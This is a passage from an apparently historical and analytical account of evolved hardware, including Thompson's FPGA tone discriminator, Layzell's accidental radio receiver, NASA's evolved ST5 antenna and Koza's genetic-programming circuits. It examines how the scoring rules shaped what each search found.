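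Without calibration, copying would have earned about a third of one percent of a perfect score under the formula. This small measurement error could still decide which circuits reproduced, because Thompson chose parents by rank and almost every other circuit in an early population scored even less.

The formula also has absolute value signs, which let a circuit assign the two voltages to the two tones in either order. Thompson included them because he thought a problem with more acceptable solutions is easier to solve.

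### Five thousand generations

Each test took five seconds, so testing 50 circuits for 5,000 generations required about two weeks of continuous tones. The whole run lasted two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project. An oscilloscope attached to the output showed what the best circuit was doing:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
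| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Mostly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady 5 V | Not steady |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V, with rare spikes | Steady 5 V, with rare spikes |
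| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

Thompson attributed the first winner's score to noise. His formula would also have given it a little credit, because its constants, which cancel for copied waves, don't quite cancel for a steady voltage. Even with calibration, the best circuit at generation 220 still mostly copied its input. But a pure copy now scored zero, so selection favoured whatever made the output differ between the tones.

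Between generations 1,100 and 1,400, the circuits lost their steady response to 1 kHz and their output became less tidy. This makes sense given the scoring rule, because a steady 5 volts for 1 kHz and a copied wave averaging 2.5 volts for 10 kHz differ by only 2.5 volts, half of the maximum. To score higher, a circuit had to lower its average output for 10 kHz. It could do this with a messy output that was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz. By generation 2,800, the high and low outputs had also swapped between the two tones.

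Thompson wrote that some of the intermediate waveforms would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, and normal design rules give it time to settle at 0 or 1 before anything uses its output. His circuits had feedback loops and no clock, so nothing ensured that the gates settled, and they could behave as analogue components.

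### The cells with no connection to the output

To find the working parts, Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half the cells. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance did not drop, the cell stayed fixed. When as many cells as possible had been fixed, 32 remained unfixed.

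Some of the remaining cells had no connected path to the output. Most of these were in the top left corner, and holding the output of one of them constant had only a small effect, such as a few unwanted pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. The automatic test missed these effects, and Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to see them. But holding the output of one cell in the bottom right constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though that output was not connected to anything. He suggested that the cells might be interacting through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

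Other writers exaggerated the story when they retold it. Davidson's *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997) counted five unconnected cells in addition to the 32, and said the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives a total of 37, and says that disabling any one of the five destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson's count of 32 appears to include the unconnected cells, and his paper reports severe damage from only one of them.

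Davidson also wrote that the circuit had fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have used. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim only that a human design would need significantly more silicon, and added that a genius might prove him wrong. His paper doesn't compare the circuit with a conventional one.

### Silent during the pulse

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson that feedback loops probably made delayed copies of the signal, which interfered with the original, but also that he didn't have the faintest idea how the circuit worked. He and Paul Layzell, a Sussex colleague, then spent months analysing it. In 1999 they published findings that ruled out the explanation he had given Davidson.

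They first drew the circuit as ordinary logic gates, in three parts. When the input goes high, it fixes the outputs of certain gates. For example, an OR gate with one input at 1 outputs 1 whatever its other input is. These gates break every feedback loop in the first two parts within 20 nanoseconds, and neither part changes state again until the input goes low. The third part is a loop that holds the output at its current value.

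The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The original test had used only continuous tones, but Thompson and Layzell tried single pulses and found that the circuit responded to their length. The output went high after a 50-microsecond pulse and low after a 500-microsecond one. It reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, though the circuit had seemed inactive for nearly all of the pulse.

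Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they looked for hidden activity in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. Routing internal signals to the chip's pins sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they managed to observe every feedback loop while the circuit worked and saw no activity. They also built a detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too short to see at a pin, and it detected none.

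Next, they simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate small chips. Neither version could tell the tones apart, so the behaviour depended on something about the FPGA that the logic diagram left out. The evolutionary record supported this. The first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had an identical logic diagram but always oscillated at the slower rate. The two differed only in details that should not have mattered, such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

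Most of the mechanism is therefore known. When a pulse ends, the first part of the circuit begins oscillating from a state that depends on the pulse's length. The other two parts convert this difference into a steady output, a step that Thompson and Layzell reproduced in simulation. The conversion depends on exact delays between the parts. The mysterious unconnected cells all lie on or beside these signals' paths, and varying the delays in simulation caused much the same faults as interfering with the cells. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the magnetic effects that Damn Interesting considered most likely.

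They could not explain how the chip retained the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating pulses, self-heating, and gates that hover between 0 and 1. They guessed that an unintended capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charged or discharged while the input was high.

Even a partial explanation has practical value. Davidson quotes Harvey asking how acceptable an evolved part would be in a safety-critical system if nobody understood it. Pierre Marchal, who led research on computer architectures in Switzerland, replied that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. Both thought safety would have to come from exhaustive testing. Thompson and Layzell's analysis gave an assurance that testing alone could not. Without knowing how the timing worked, they established that the circuit returns to the same logic state every time the input goes high, so it is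 very unlikely to work for months and then drift into a different pattern of behaviour.

### One chip and one temperature

During the run, the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. The final circuit worked perfectly over that 10 °C range. To test it outside that range, Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

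The circuit kept working at both temperatures, but its output was wrong for a small fraction of the time. It sometimes dropped to 0 volts for the fast tone at 43.0 °C and rose to 5 volts for the slow tone at 23.5 °C. At the original temperature, the output was steadily high for anything above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for anything below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin for both test tones. Heating or cooling the circuit moved these boundaries past one of the tones. We should expect this of a circuit that measures time by the physical properties of its components, since those properties change with temperature.

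Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new region, the population had recovered completely. When he moved this new population back, its best circuit did worse in the original region, but another member worked perfectly there.

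The 1999 analysis says that performance degraded on a separate chip of the same model but gives no figure. Damn Interesting's statement that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips is fair. These reports do not support the stronger claim that it worked on only one chip.

The sensitivity was still a serious defect in a product. Testing on real hardware had removed the gap between simulation and reality, but Thompson scored the circuits on only one corner of one chip in one laboratory, so depending on peculiarities of that corner didn't lower a circuit's score. An engineer who wanted a design to manufacture could reasonably call the result an exploit, but Thompson would not, because he had set out to see what evolution could do when it was free to use the physics of the silicon.

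### Evolving for robustness

As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten XC6216 chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would need to work in all of these conditions to score well. The chips could run at the same time, so the tests would take no longer than testing on one chip.

He later tried this with five chips. Gordon and Bentley report that he further evolved the final population of the tone experiment, with the chips held at the limits of what he called an operational envelope. The envelope covered temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and packaging, nearby electronics, output load and the circuit's position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. That is encouraging for a circuit with no clock, but well short of what a manufacturer would need.

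Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, added a 6 MHz clock signal that the evolving circuit could use or ignore. Gordon and Bentley say that the evolved circuit used it. The clock ticks about 300 times while the fast tone is high and 3,000 times while the slow tone is high, and because it is external, its speed doesn't depend on the temperature of the cells. The five-chip run had no such clock, so the clock probably made robustness easier to achieve.

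A digital simulation of the new circuit behaved exactly like the real one, which was not true of the original discriminator. Nothing in the encoding required a digital design, but the demand for robustness seems to have favoured one, for much the same reason that engineers adopted digital rules. This casts some doubt on the hope that freeing evolution from those rules would also produce practical circuits. But Gordon and Bentley add that the simulation showed many brief transient signals, which led Thompson to suggest that evolution can find digital circuits that human designers' methods would miss.

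### The lost chip and its replacement

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after these experiments. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that this mattered so much because Xilinx had published what every configuration bit did, which let researchers evolve the bits directly. FPGA makers then stopped documenting their formats and began to encrypt them, for reasons of cost and security. Other accounts of the field's decline put more weight on slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Whitley and colleagues reject that explanation, although they call the 3.5 seconds it took to load each circuit by far their most limiting obstacle.

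Whitley and colleagues could do their own work because outside programmers had reverse-engineered the format of the iCE40, a cheap FPGA made by Lattice. The team used 96 of its logic blocks and no clock. To check whether supposedly identical chips still differed, they loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips. It ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of almost 6 percent.

They then evolved a slower oscillator, rewarding circuits for producing close to a target number of pulses in one second. The best circuit reached the target, but its pulses were irregular and its frequency wandered by up to 100 Hz. The score ignored the spacing between pulses.

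This oscillator fits the popular story much better than Thompson's discriminator does. On two other chips of the same model it produced no output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to 0 volts. The output recovered as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start.

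In 2021, Whitley and colleagues were still trying to evolve the tone discriminator. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported success on an iCE40, using a setup that mapped the XC6200's cells onto the newer chip. The setup could also load more than 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier methods, which removes much of the loading delay that had held back Whitley's group.

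## The oscillator experiment that produced a radio receiver

Thompson could measure his chip only at its pins, and he had to work with the logic cells its manufacturer had chosen. Paul Layzell, who helped him analyse the tone discriminator, built his own device to get around both problems. He used it in one experiment to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regularly repeating signal. Half of his runs succeeded. The experiment is better known for some other circuits, which scored highly by picking up radio waves from computers in the laboratory.

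### The evolvable motherboard

Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, argued that nobody yet knew which components were best for evolution, and that commercial chips offered little choice. His motherboard accepts small plug-in boards carrying whatever components the experimenter wants. Each board connects to up to eight lines of a grid, and a switch can join any two lines. The grid is triangular because each pair of lines needs only one switch.

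Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, describe a 48 by 48 grid with about 1,500 switches, which a computer can set in less than a millisecond. The genotype determines which switches are on. The switches are semiconductor devices with some resistance, capacitance and inductance, so they connect a circuit's parts and can also affect its behaviour.

For the oscillator experiment, Layzell plugged in ten transistors and no capacitors. The target frequency was 25 kHz, or one cycle every 40 microseconds. Engineers normally set this timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. But large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip and usually have to be added outside it, which adds cost, so a precise oscillator without them would have been useful.

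### Credit for noise

In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and the search never got started. A loop of logic gates will usually oscillate, but a network of transistors does so only at precise operating voltages and currents, which a random network is extremely unlikely to have. With no oscillation anywhere in the population, selection had no basis for favoring one circuit over another, the same kind of flat fitness landscape that Hinton and Nowlan had built deliberately.

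Layzell therefore rewarded output amplitude even if the signal was only noise. This was a sensible form of partial credit, which machine-learning researchers would call reward shaping. An oscillator is roughly an amplifier that feeds enough of its output back into its input to sustain its signal, so a circuit that amplifies noise already has the amplification and still needs the feedback.

The full scoring rule appears in Bird and Layzell (2002), *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*:

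$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60 \text{ Hz} \\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60 \text{ Hz} \end{cases}$$

Here a is the average amplitude of the output and f is its average frequency, both over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, so f_min/f_max is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and lower for an erratic one. The part in brackets is largest when f equals the target and falls to zero at 0 and 50 kHz. The 60 Hz limit kept the circuits from earning frequency credit for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British electricity supply, so Layzell had anticipated one signal from outside the circuit.

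A converter turned the output's frequency into a voltage, with 3 volts representing 25 kHz, but it responded only to signals above 10 millivolts. Bird and Layzell use the letter k for the converter's constant as well. If the two are the same and amplitude is also in volts, the frequency term is worth up to 3 points, and some invented signals would score as follows:

| Output | Amplitude credit | Frequency credit | Total |
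|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 mV of noise, too faint for the converter | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 30 mV, averaging 20 kHz, f_min/f_max = 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 30 mV, averaging 20 kHz, f_min/f_max = 0.9 | 0.03 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 100 mV, steady 25 kHz | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |

Noise added very little to a circuit's score, but Layzell chose parents by rank, so it was enough to favour a noisy circuit over a silent one. Further amplification could then raise a signal above 10 millivolts, where its frequency began to count towards the score. The scoring rule did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself.

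### Ten oscillators and some radios

Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator with a frequency within 1 percent of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies.

Nobody worked out exactly how the successful oscillators produced their frequencies. Thompson had earlier evolved a slow oscillator in simulation that combined two fast signals of nearly equal frequency, but a typical circuit of Layzell's did not work that way. Replacing its transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. The circuit did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the real one. They suspected that the switches were important but could not probe the circuitry inside them. Layzell had designed the motherboard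 partly to make evolved circuits easier to analyse, but it only partly achieved this.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. On an oscilloscope, their outputs were only around 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The 20 samples covered only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

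Bird and Layzell attribute the result to the reward for amplifying noise. That reward explains how the search arrived at amplifiers, but if the scale in the table is right, 50 millivolts would add only 0.05 points. Nearly all of a radio's high score would then have come from the frequency term, so the short sample mattered at least as much as the reward for amplifying noise.

A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that doesn't drain the faint signal the aerial collects. The circuits used the motherboard's printed metal tracks as an aerial. The tracks led to an open programmable switch, which had an impedance of at least 100 million ohms and so let almost no current through. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed. Bird and Layzell took this to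 confirm that the impedance was very high.

An editing error in the 2003 article made it sound as if the researchers had set up the aerial themselves. The journal later corrected "We achieved this" to "The circuits achieved this".

Popular accounts tend to leave out the ten successful runs. Graham-Rowe's *New Scientist* story, *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (2002), describes the radio as the experiment's winner and says the researchers were still mystified as to why. The scoring rule explains much of this, although nobody identified the mutations involved. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) also omits the working oscillators. It credits a team from Duke University, although Layzell and Bird had worked at Sussex, perhaps because a copy of the paper is on a Duke website.

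### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. Current could flow to ground through the oscilloscope's resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuits had come to depend on that path. He confirmed this with a circuit simulator, in which the circuit worked when he added a resistance to represent the oscilloscope.

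Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Despite the laboratory's good power supplies and extensive filtering, the circuits apparently reacted to a tiny disturbance in the supply voltage. When the researchers loaded the same design again, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off, so the circuits did not need the iron to work.

The circuit failed to oscillate if the computer set the switches in a different order from the original one. Bird and Layzell suggested that the original order left behind an electrical charge that the circuit needed to start. If so, the genotype did not fully describe the working circuit, since the same final switch settings could produce a circuit that oscillated or one that did not.

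Other laboratories had similar problems. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center told Sam Williams about experiments that had accidentally used a faulty wire to power the circuits. Replacing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

### Could a simulation evolve a new sense?

Bird and Layzell thought the radio was most interesting as a new kind of sensor. They compared it to a bone that helped support the gills in fish, later propped up the jaw, and eventually became part of the ear. Nobody had specified hearing as a possible use for the bone, just as nobody had given Layzell's circuits a radio input.

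Bird and Layzell argue that evolution in a simulation can't, in practice, construct a new sensor. The programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes each sensor and leave out whatever seems irrelevant, or the simulation becomes too slow to run. Evolution can then choose only from the finite list of interactions the programmer included, which they don't count as constructing a new sensor. They think constructing one requires a physical device whose parts have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of stimulus.

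They knew of only one earlier device that qualified. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask placed platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. When he passed a current between them, iron threads grew along the paths where the current was strongest, and unused threads dissolved. A trainer rewarded good behaviour by raising the limit on the total current, which let the threads grow more. Vibration, temperature, magnetism and chemistry all affected the threads. In about half a day, Pask trained one dish to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, and he grew threads in other dishes that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

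Pask's ear supports the claim about physical materials, but it differs from the radio in two ways. Pask used no genotypes or population, so his method was closer to training an animal than to running an evolutionary algorithm. He also chose sound as the target and left open only how the threads would detect it, whereas nobody in Layzell's experiment was looking for radio waves.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way* that the radio's kind of cheating was possible only in a physical medium. That is true of receiving real radio waves, but their own collection includes plenty of unforeseen exploits in software. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, agents learned to climb onto a box and ride it to their opponents' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, a rule the programmers had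 set without realising what it allowed.

Bird and Layzell could reply that box surfing is a new use of existing abilities, not a new sense. Bird and colleagues compare a new use to making new words from an alphabet, and a new sense to adding letters to it. But physics also fixes in advance what a circuit can respond to, as Tim Taylor argues in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor 2018). In his view, the laws of nature always allowed these possibilities, and a surprising organism or circuit exposes a gap in the observer's model. A programmer's model of a complicated simulation can have such gaps too.

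*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor 2014) suggests how a simulated organism might gain a new sense. If a part that evolved to move a limb also happens to respond to light, selection could later make use of that response, and the part would become a simple eye. The programmer would have to include light and the part's response to it, but would not have to label anything as a sensor. In *Untidy Evolution*, Miller and Hartmann made an early attempt at a simulated "physics" that evolution could exploit, using noisy components that resembled logic gates.

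This seems to answer the claim that simulated evolution can never produce a new sensor, unless "new" means that the programmer did not include the stimulus. In that sense, the claim is true almost by definition. Bird and colleagues were more cautious in 2003, calling it undecided whether pure computation could generate such basic elements. The argument is much stronger as a practical one, because Layzell's simulator reproduced the oscilloscope's effect only after he knew to add it, and his oscillators failed in simulation even with all the stray capacitance he expected. Taylor (2021), in *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building*, agrees that such innovations are generally absent from computational systems, because their objects usually interact in only one way.

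Researchers have not followed up the idea much. *Evolution in Materio* describes a later motherboard connected to a liquid crystal display, with switches as the only other active components in the evolving circuit. Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, found that little had been done on evolving real sensors since Pask and Thompson, mainly because the physical parts of a robot's sensors can't easily change. He proposes giving robots sensors that pick up a very wide range of signals and letting software search for useful ways to interpret them, but he has not yet tested this.

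### Invention or failure

The radio failed as an oscillator. Its signal would stop if someone moved it away from the computers, and its frequency drifted even when it was beside them. It was an exploit in the ordinary sense, because Layzell wanted a circuit that generated 25 kHz and would have rejected one that relayed a signal from elsewhere.

Calling it an invention is more generous, since radio receivers and transistor amplifiers already existed and this one had no evident use. But using an open switch and some stray tracks as an aerial input was original, and no one had built that idea into the search. Layzell told Williams that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor". Although the radio was a poor solution to the engineering problem, Bird valued it as a vivid example for thinking about how new senses arise, a question about evolution that the experiment was not designed to address.

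Removing the bonus for noise would have been a poor fix, because the search had failed without it. A longer sample would have exposed the wandering frequency. Shielding the board from radio waves would have addressed the source more directly, although the computer running the search had to stay connected to the board. The 100-millivolt minimum in Layzell's standard for a successful run already excluded the radios he found. Adding that minimum to the fitness function might have worked, but it might instead have produced radios with stronger output.

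## Evolved antennas and circuits that engineers used

Jason Lohn, the NASA researcher whose circuits had come to depend on a faulty wire, also worked with Gregory Hornby, Derek Linden and others to evolve an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5). This NASA mission launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006 to study how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, call the antenna the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

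### What the antenna had to do

Each satellite was about half a metre across and carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath. Linden, Hornby and colleagues give the original requirements:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gain from 40° to 80° off vertical, all the way round | At least 0 dBic |
| VSWR when transmitting, at 8,470 MHz | Below 1.2 |
| VSWR when receiving, at 7,209.125 MHz | Below 1.5 |
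| Input impedance | 50 ohms |
| Mass | Below 165 g |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |

Gain is how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction. A gain of 0 dBic matches an ideal antenna that sends circularly polarised waves equally in all directions. VSWR, the voltage standing wave ratio, shows how much of the signal bounces back because the antenna's impedance doesn't match that of the cable. If the ratio is s, the reflected share of the power is

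$$\left(\frac{s-1}{s+1}\right)^2$$

so the two limits allow reflections of about 0.8 percent and 4 percent.

### Drawing a bent wire

The team ran two evolutionary algorithms, one that evolved a list of numbers and one that evolved a tree of drawing instructions. The drawing program starts with a feed wire 0.4 cm long, pointing straight up, and tracks its current position and heading. A "forward" instruction adds a straight piece of wire and moves to its end. Three "rotate" instructions turn the heading about the x, y or z axis. A mutation to an early rotation therefore swings all the wire that follows it, much as a change to one of Sims's leg nodes altered every leg.

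For the original orbit, the tree encoded only one arm, confined to a quarter of the space around the vertical axis. The program then copied the arm three times, rotating each copy a further 90 degrees.

A simulator calculated the finished antenna's gain and VSWR, and the search tried to make this product as small as possible:

$$F = \text{VSWR score} \times \text{gain error} \times \text{gain outliers}$$

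The gain error was a version of least-squares error, measured every 5 degrees, and the outlier term counted the points where gain fell below the minimum. The VSWR score rewarded reductions in VSWR strongly until an antenna met the limits, less strongly just below them, and not at all below 1.1. Beyond that point, better impedance matching did not improve an antenna's score, whereas Krcah's jumpers scored higher for every extra centimetre of height.

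### A new orbit and a new score

The best of the first designs, ST5-3-10, met all the requirements and was going through flight tests when the mission changed. *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) attributes the change to a different launch vehicle, which would put the satellites into a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's strength, between vertical and 40 degrees.

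Hornby and colleagues write in their abstract that they evolved the new antennas by adjusting the fitness function, but they also changed the search space. Every antenna in the original space had four identical arms arranged symmetrically. Such arms cancel each other's signal straight up, so none of these antennas could have met the new requirement under any fitness function. The team switched to a single arm and ruled out branching wires, which had proved hard to build precisely enough.

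The new score gave each angle its own target gain T and a lower limit L. For a gain of g, the penalty was

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \ge T \\ T-g & \text{if } L \le g < T \\ (T-L)+3(L-g) & \text{if } g < L \end{cases}$$

From vertical to 80 degrees, T was 2 dBic and L was 0. Before weighting, a gain of 1 dBic therefore carried a penalty of 1 point, and a gain of −1 dBic carried a penalty of 5. The angles from 40 to 80 degrees counted roughly eight to ten times as much as those nearer vertical. Because the satellites would spin at about 40 revolutions per minute, the team replaced the outlier count with a penalty for variation in gain around the axis.

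As printed, this formula has a loophole. If an antenna reached every target, its gain penalty would be zero, and so would the product, no matter how much signal the antenna reflected. The code may have added a constant that isn't in the paper. In any case, the targets were stricter than the mission's requirements, so few antennas were likely to reach all of them, and a laboratory test would have shown if one reflected too much.

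Hornby and colleagues also allowed for imperfect manufacture. They simulated random construction errors and kept the worse score, so a design that worked only when built perfectly would score badly. Thompson had proposed testing each circuit on several chips for a similar reason.

Within a month of the change, the team had evolved and built new antennas. One of them, ST5-33-142-7, passed its tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs stray reflections. It was a single wire with several odd bends, and the team thought an expert would have been unlikely to produce it.

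### Against the conventional antenna

The mission's managers had already hired a contractor, who designed a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound into a spiral. Linden and colleagues compared the two kinds on a full mock-up of the satellite:

| Pair of antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the helix. It also didn't need a phasing circuit, the electronics that feed a helix's wires in the right sequence, so it had fewer parts that could fail.

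NASA flew both types of antenna, so the result for the mixed pair is probably a better guide to what the satellites gained than the 93 percent figure. However, the paper's patterns for a mixed pair come from ST5-104.33, an evolved design that did not fly. Hornby and colleagues say that their antennas outperformed the contractor's for the original orbit, although the team had earlier described the performance as comparable.

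The same group then evolved an antenna element for TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite with an array of 46 elements. The specification called for two types of element, one that would only receive and one that would transmit and receive. The search found a single design that met the requirements for both types, and laboratory measurements of it agreed well with the simulation.

### Growing a circuit from a program

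John Koza of Stanford University was the best-known advocate of genetic programming, which applies Holland's method to computer programs. His programs were trees of functions, and crossover swapped branches between them. To design an analogue circuit, he evolved a program whose instructions built the circuit.

Construction starts from an "embryo", often a single wire that the program may modify. Some of the program's functions replace a wire with a resistor, capacitor, inductor or transistor. Others split a wire in series or in parallel, or connect two distant points. A program could split the starting wire into two halves, turn the first half into an inductor, and run a capacitor from the joint to ground. Repeating these steps on the second half adds another rung to what engineers call a ladder filter. The inductors obstruct high frequencies and the capacitors divert them to ground, so mainly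 low frequencies reach the output.

*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) describes a run that evolved a filter circuit. The best circuit in the first random generation had one working part, a capacitor to ground. It filtered the signal slightly, which gave selection a starting point. A random circuit with four parts would probably have scored worse, because all four would need to be in the right places with matching values. The final circuit was a seven-rung ladder that infringed a patent George Campbell had received in 1917.

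Koza also tried to match the performance of six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, and of six patented lens systems. In each group, only one evolved design infringed the patent. The others used the inventor's principle in a different structure or solved the problem in another way. On a longer list of 21 patented inventions, which includes older circuits such as Campbell's, 11 of the evolved versions infringed. Koza's conclusion that most of his results of this kind were new solutions is therefore true of the two groups of six but not of the longer list.

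Koza says the search finds new solutions because a patent covers only one of many ways to meet a specification, and the search is not biased toward the one a person thought of. He adds that the fitness measure generally leaves out some of what the inventor had in mind. The same kind of omission produced Gagné's impractically thick lens, so a solution that falls outside a patent may also have a fault the inventor knew to avoid.

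Some evolved designs were patented. In 2005, Koza, Martin Keane and Matthew Streeter received a US patent for evolved rules for tuning industrial controllers. These rules outperformed the standard Ziegler-Nichols rules.

### What "human-competitive" means

Koza calls an automatically produced result human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria:

| | The result |
|---|---|
| A | Was patented in the past, improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today |
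| B | Equals or beats one that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new science at the time |
| C | Equals or beats one in an archive kept by a recognised panel of experts |
| D | Is publishable as new science, however it was made |
| E | Equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem with a record of steady improvement |
| F | Equals or beats one that counted as an achievement when first discovered |
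| G | Solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field |
| H | Holds its own in, or wins, a regulated contest against people or programs they wrote |

By 2010 he knew of 76 results from genetic programming that qualified. A result can earn the label without being better than a human expert's work. A rediscovery of a 1917 filter counts under criteria A and F, and so does a robot-soccer program that finished in the middle of 34 human-written entries. Criterion E is much harder to meet because the result is compared with the best current human work.

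### How much did people build in?

Koza argued that his group supplied very little expertise. The functions that built lenses filled in the rows of the table that optical designers use to describe a lens, and those that built circuits inserted ordinary components. *On the Theory of Designing Circuits using Genetic Programming* (Andre, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), an earlier paper by Koza and his collaborators, also made a minimum of domain knowledge part of its theme.

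This is a reasonable defence of the encoding, but the encoding is only part of the setup. The simulator contained a lot of knowledge about how components behave, and a person had to turn the specification into a score. The encoding also limits what the search can find. Gordon and Bentley call this representational bias, and class it as a strong bias because the search cannot violate it. The ST5 team chose a wire antenna based on their experience designing them, and their four-arm rule made the later requirement impossible to meet. It seems fair to credit the engineers with the type of antenna and evolution with its shape.

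McConaghy and Gielen, who worked on software for the chip industry, raised a more damaging objection in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* (2005). They noted that researchers often cited evolved analogue circuits as a success, yet industrial use "remains elusive". Their main complaint was that the designs were not robust enough. A manufacturer needs a circuit that still works when its components vary, which means simulating each candidate under many conditions. They estimated that doing this for a reasonable circuit problem would take 150 years on a cluster of 1,000 computers running at 1 GHz.

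*Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs* (2007) reports that making heavy use of existing designs cut the computation by orders of magnitude and made the results easier to trust. This brought genetic programming closer to practical use, but gave up much of the independence from human expertise that Koza had valued.

### Why the scores could be trusted

The ST5 antenna was easier to put into use than Koza's circuits or Lipson and Pollack's robots, largely because its behavior was easier to simulate. A stiff metal wire has a simple shape and well-known electrical properties, and its gain follows from established physics. Friction on a robot's limbs is much harder to model. Linden and colleagues argue for evolutionary design only in fields with simulators that are fast, accurate and capable enough.

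The mission also set limits that a researcher inventing a task might forget. The antenna had to fit inside a small cylinder, so it could not raise its score by growing larger, as Krcah's towers did. It also had to maintain its gain all the way around, so high gain in one direction could not make up for low gain in another. Such requirements can still be wrong or become outdated, as happened when the orbit changed, but the engineers knew about that change and could revise how designs were scored.

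Finally, the team measured the antenna before NASA used it. If the simulator had overestimated a wire's gain, the measurements in the chamber would have shown the error. Koza's circuits had a good simulator for nominal components, and many had a precise specification taken from a patent. But a score based on nominal components is weak evidence of how thousands of slightly different copies would perform. The ST5 team needed only a few antennas and could test the ones they built.

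### Radio chips with strange layouts

Researchers still evolve antennas in a similar way. In a 2024 report, Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues build antennas from primitive shapes and compare each one's simulated gain pattern with a target. Their program also rejects designs with short circuits early and breeds new candidates without waiting for a whole generation to finish. The same arrangement for breeding favoured simple robots in GOLEM.

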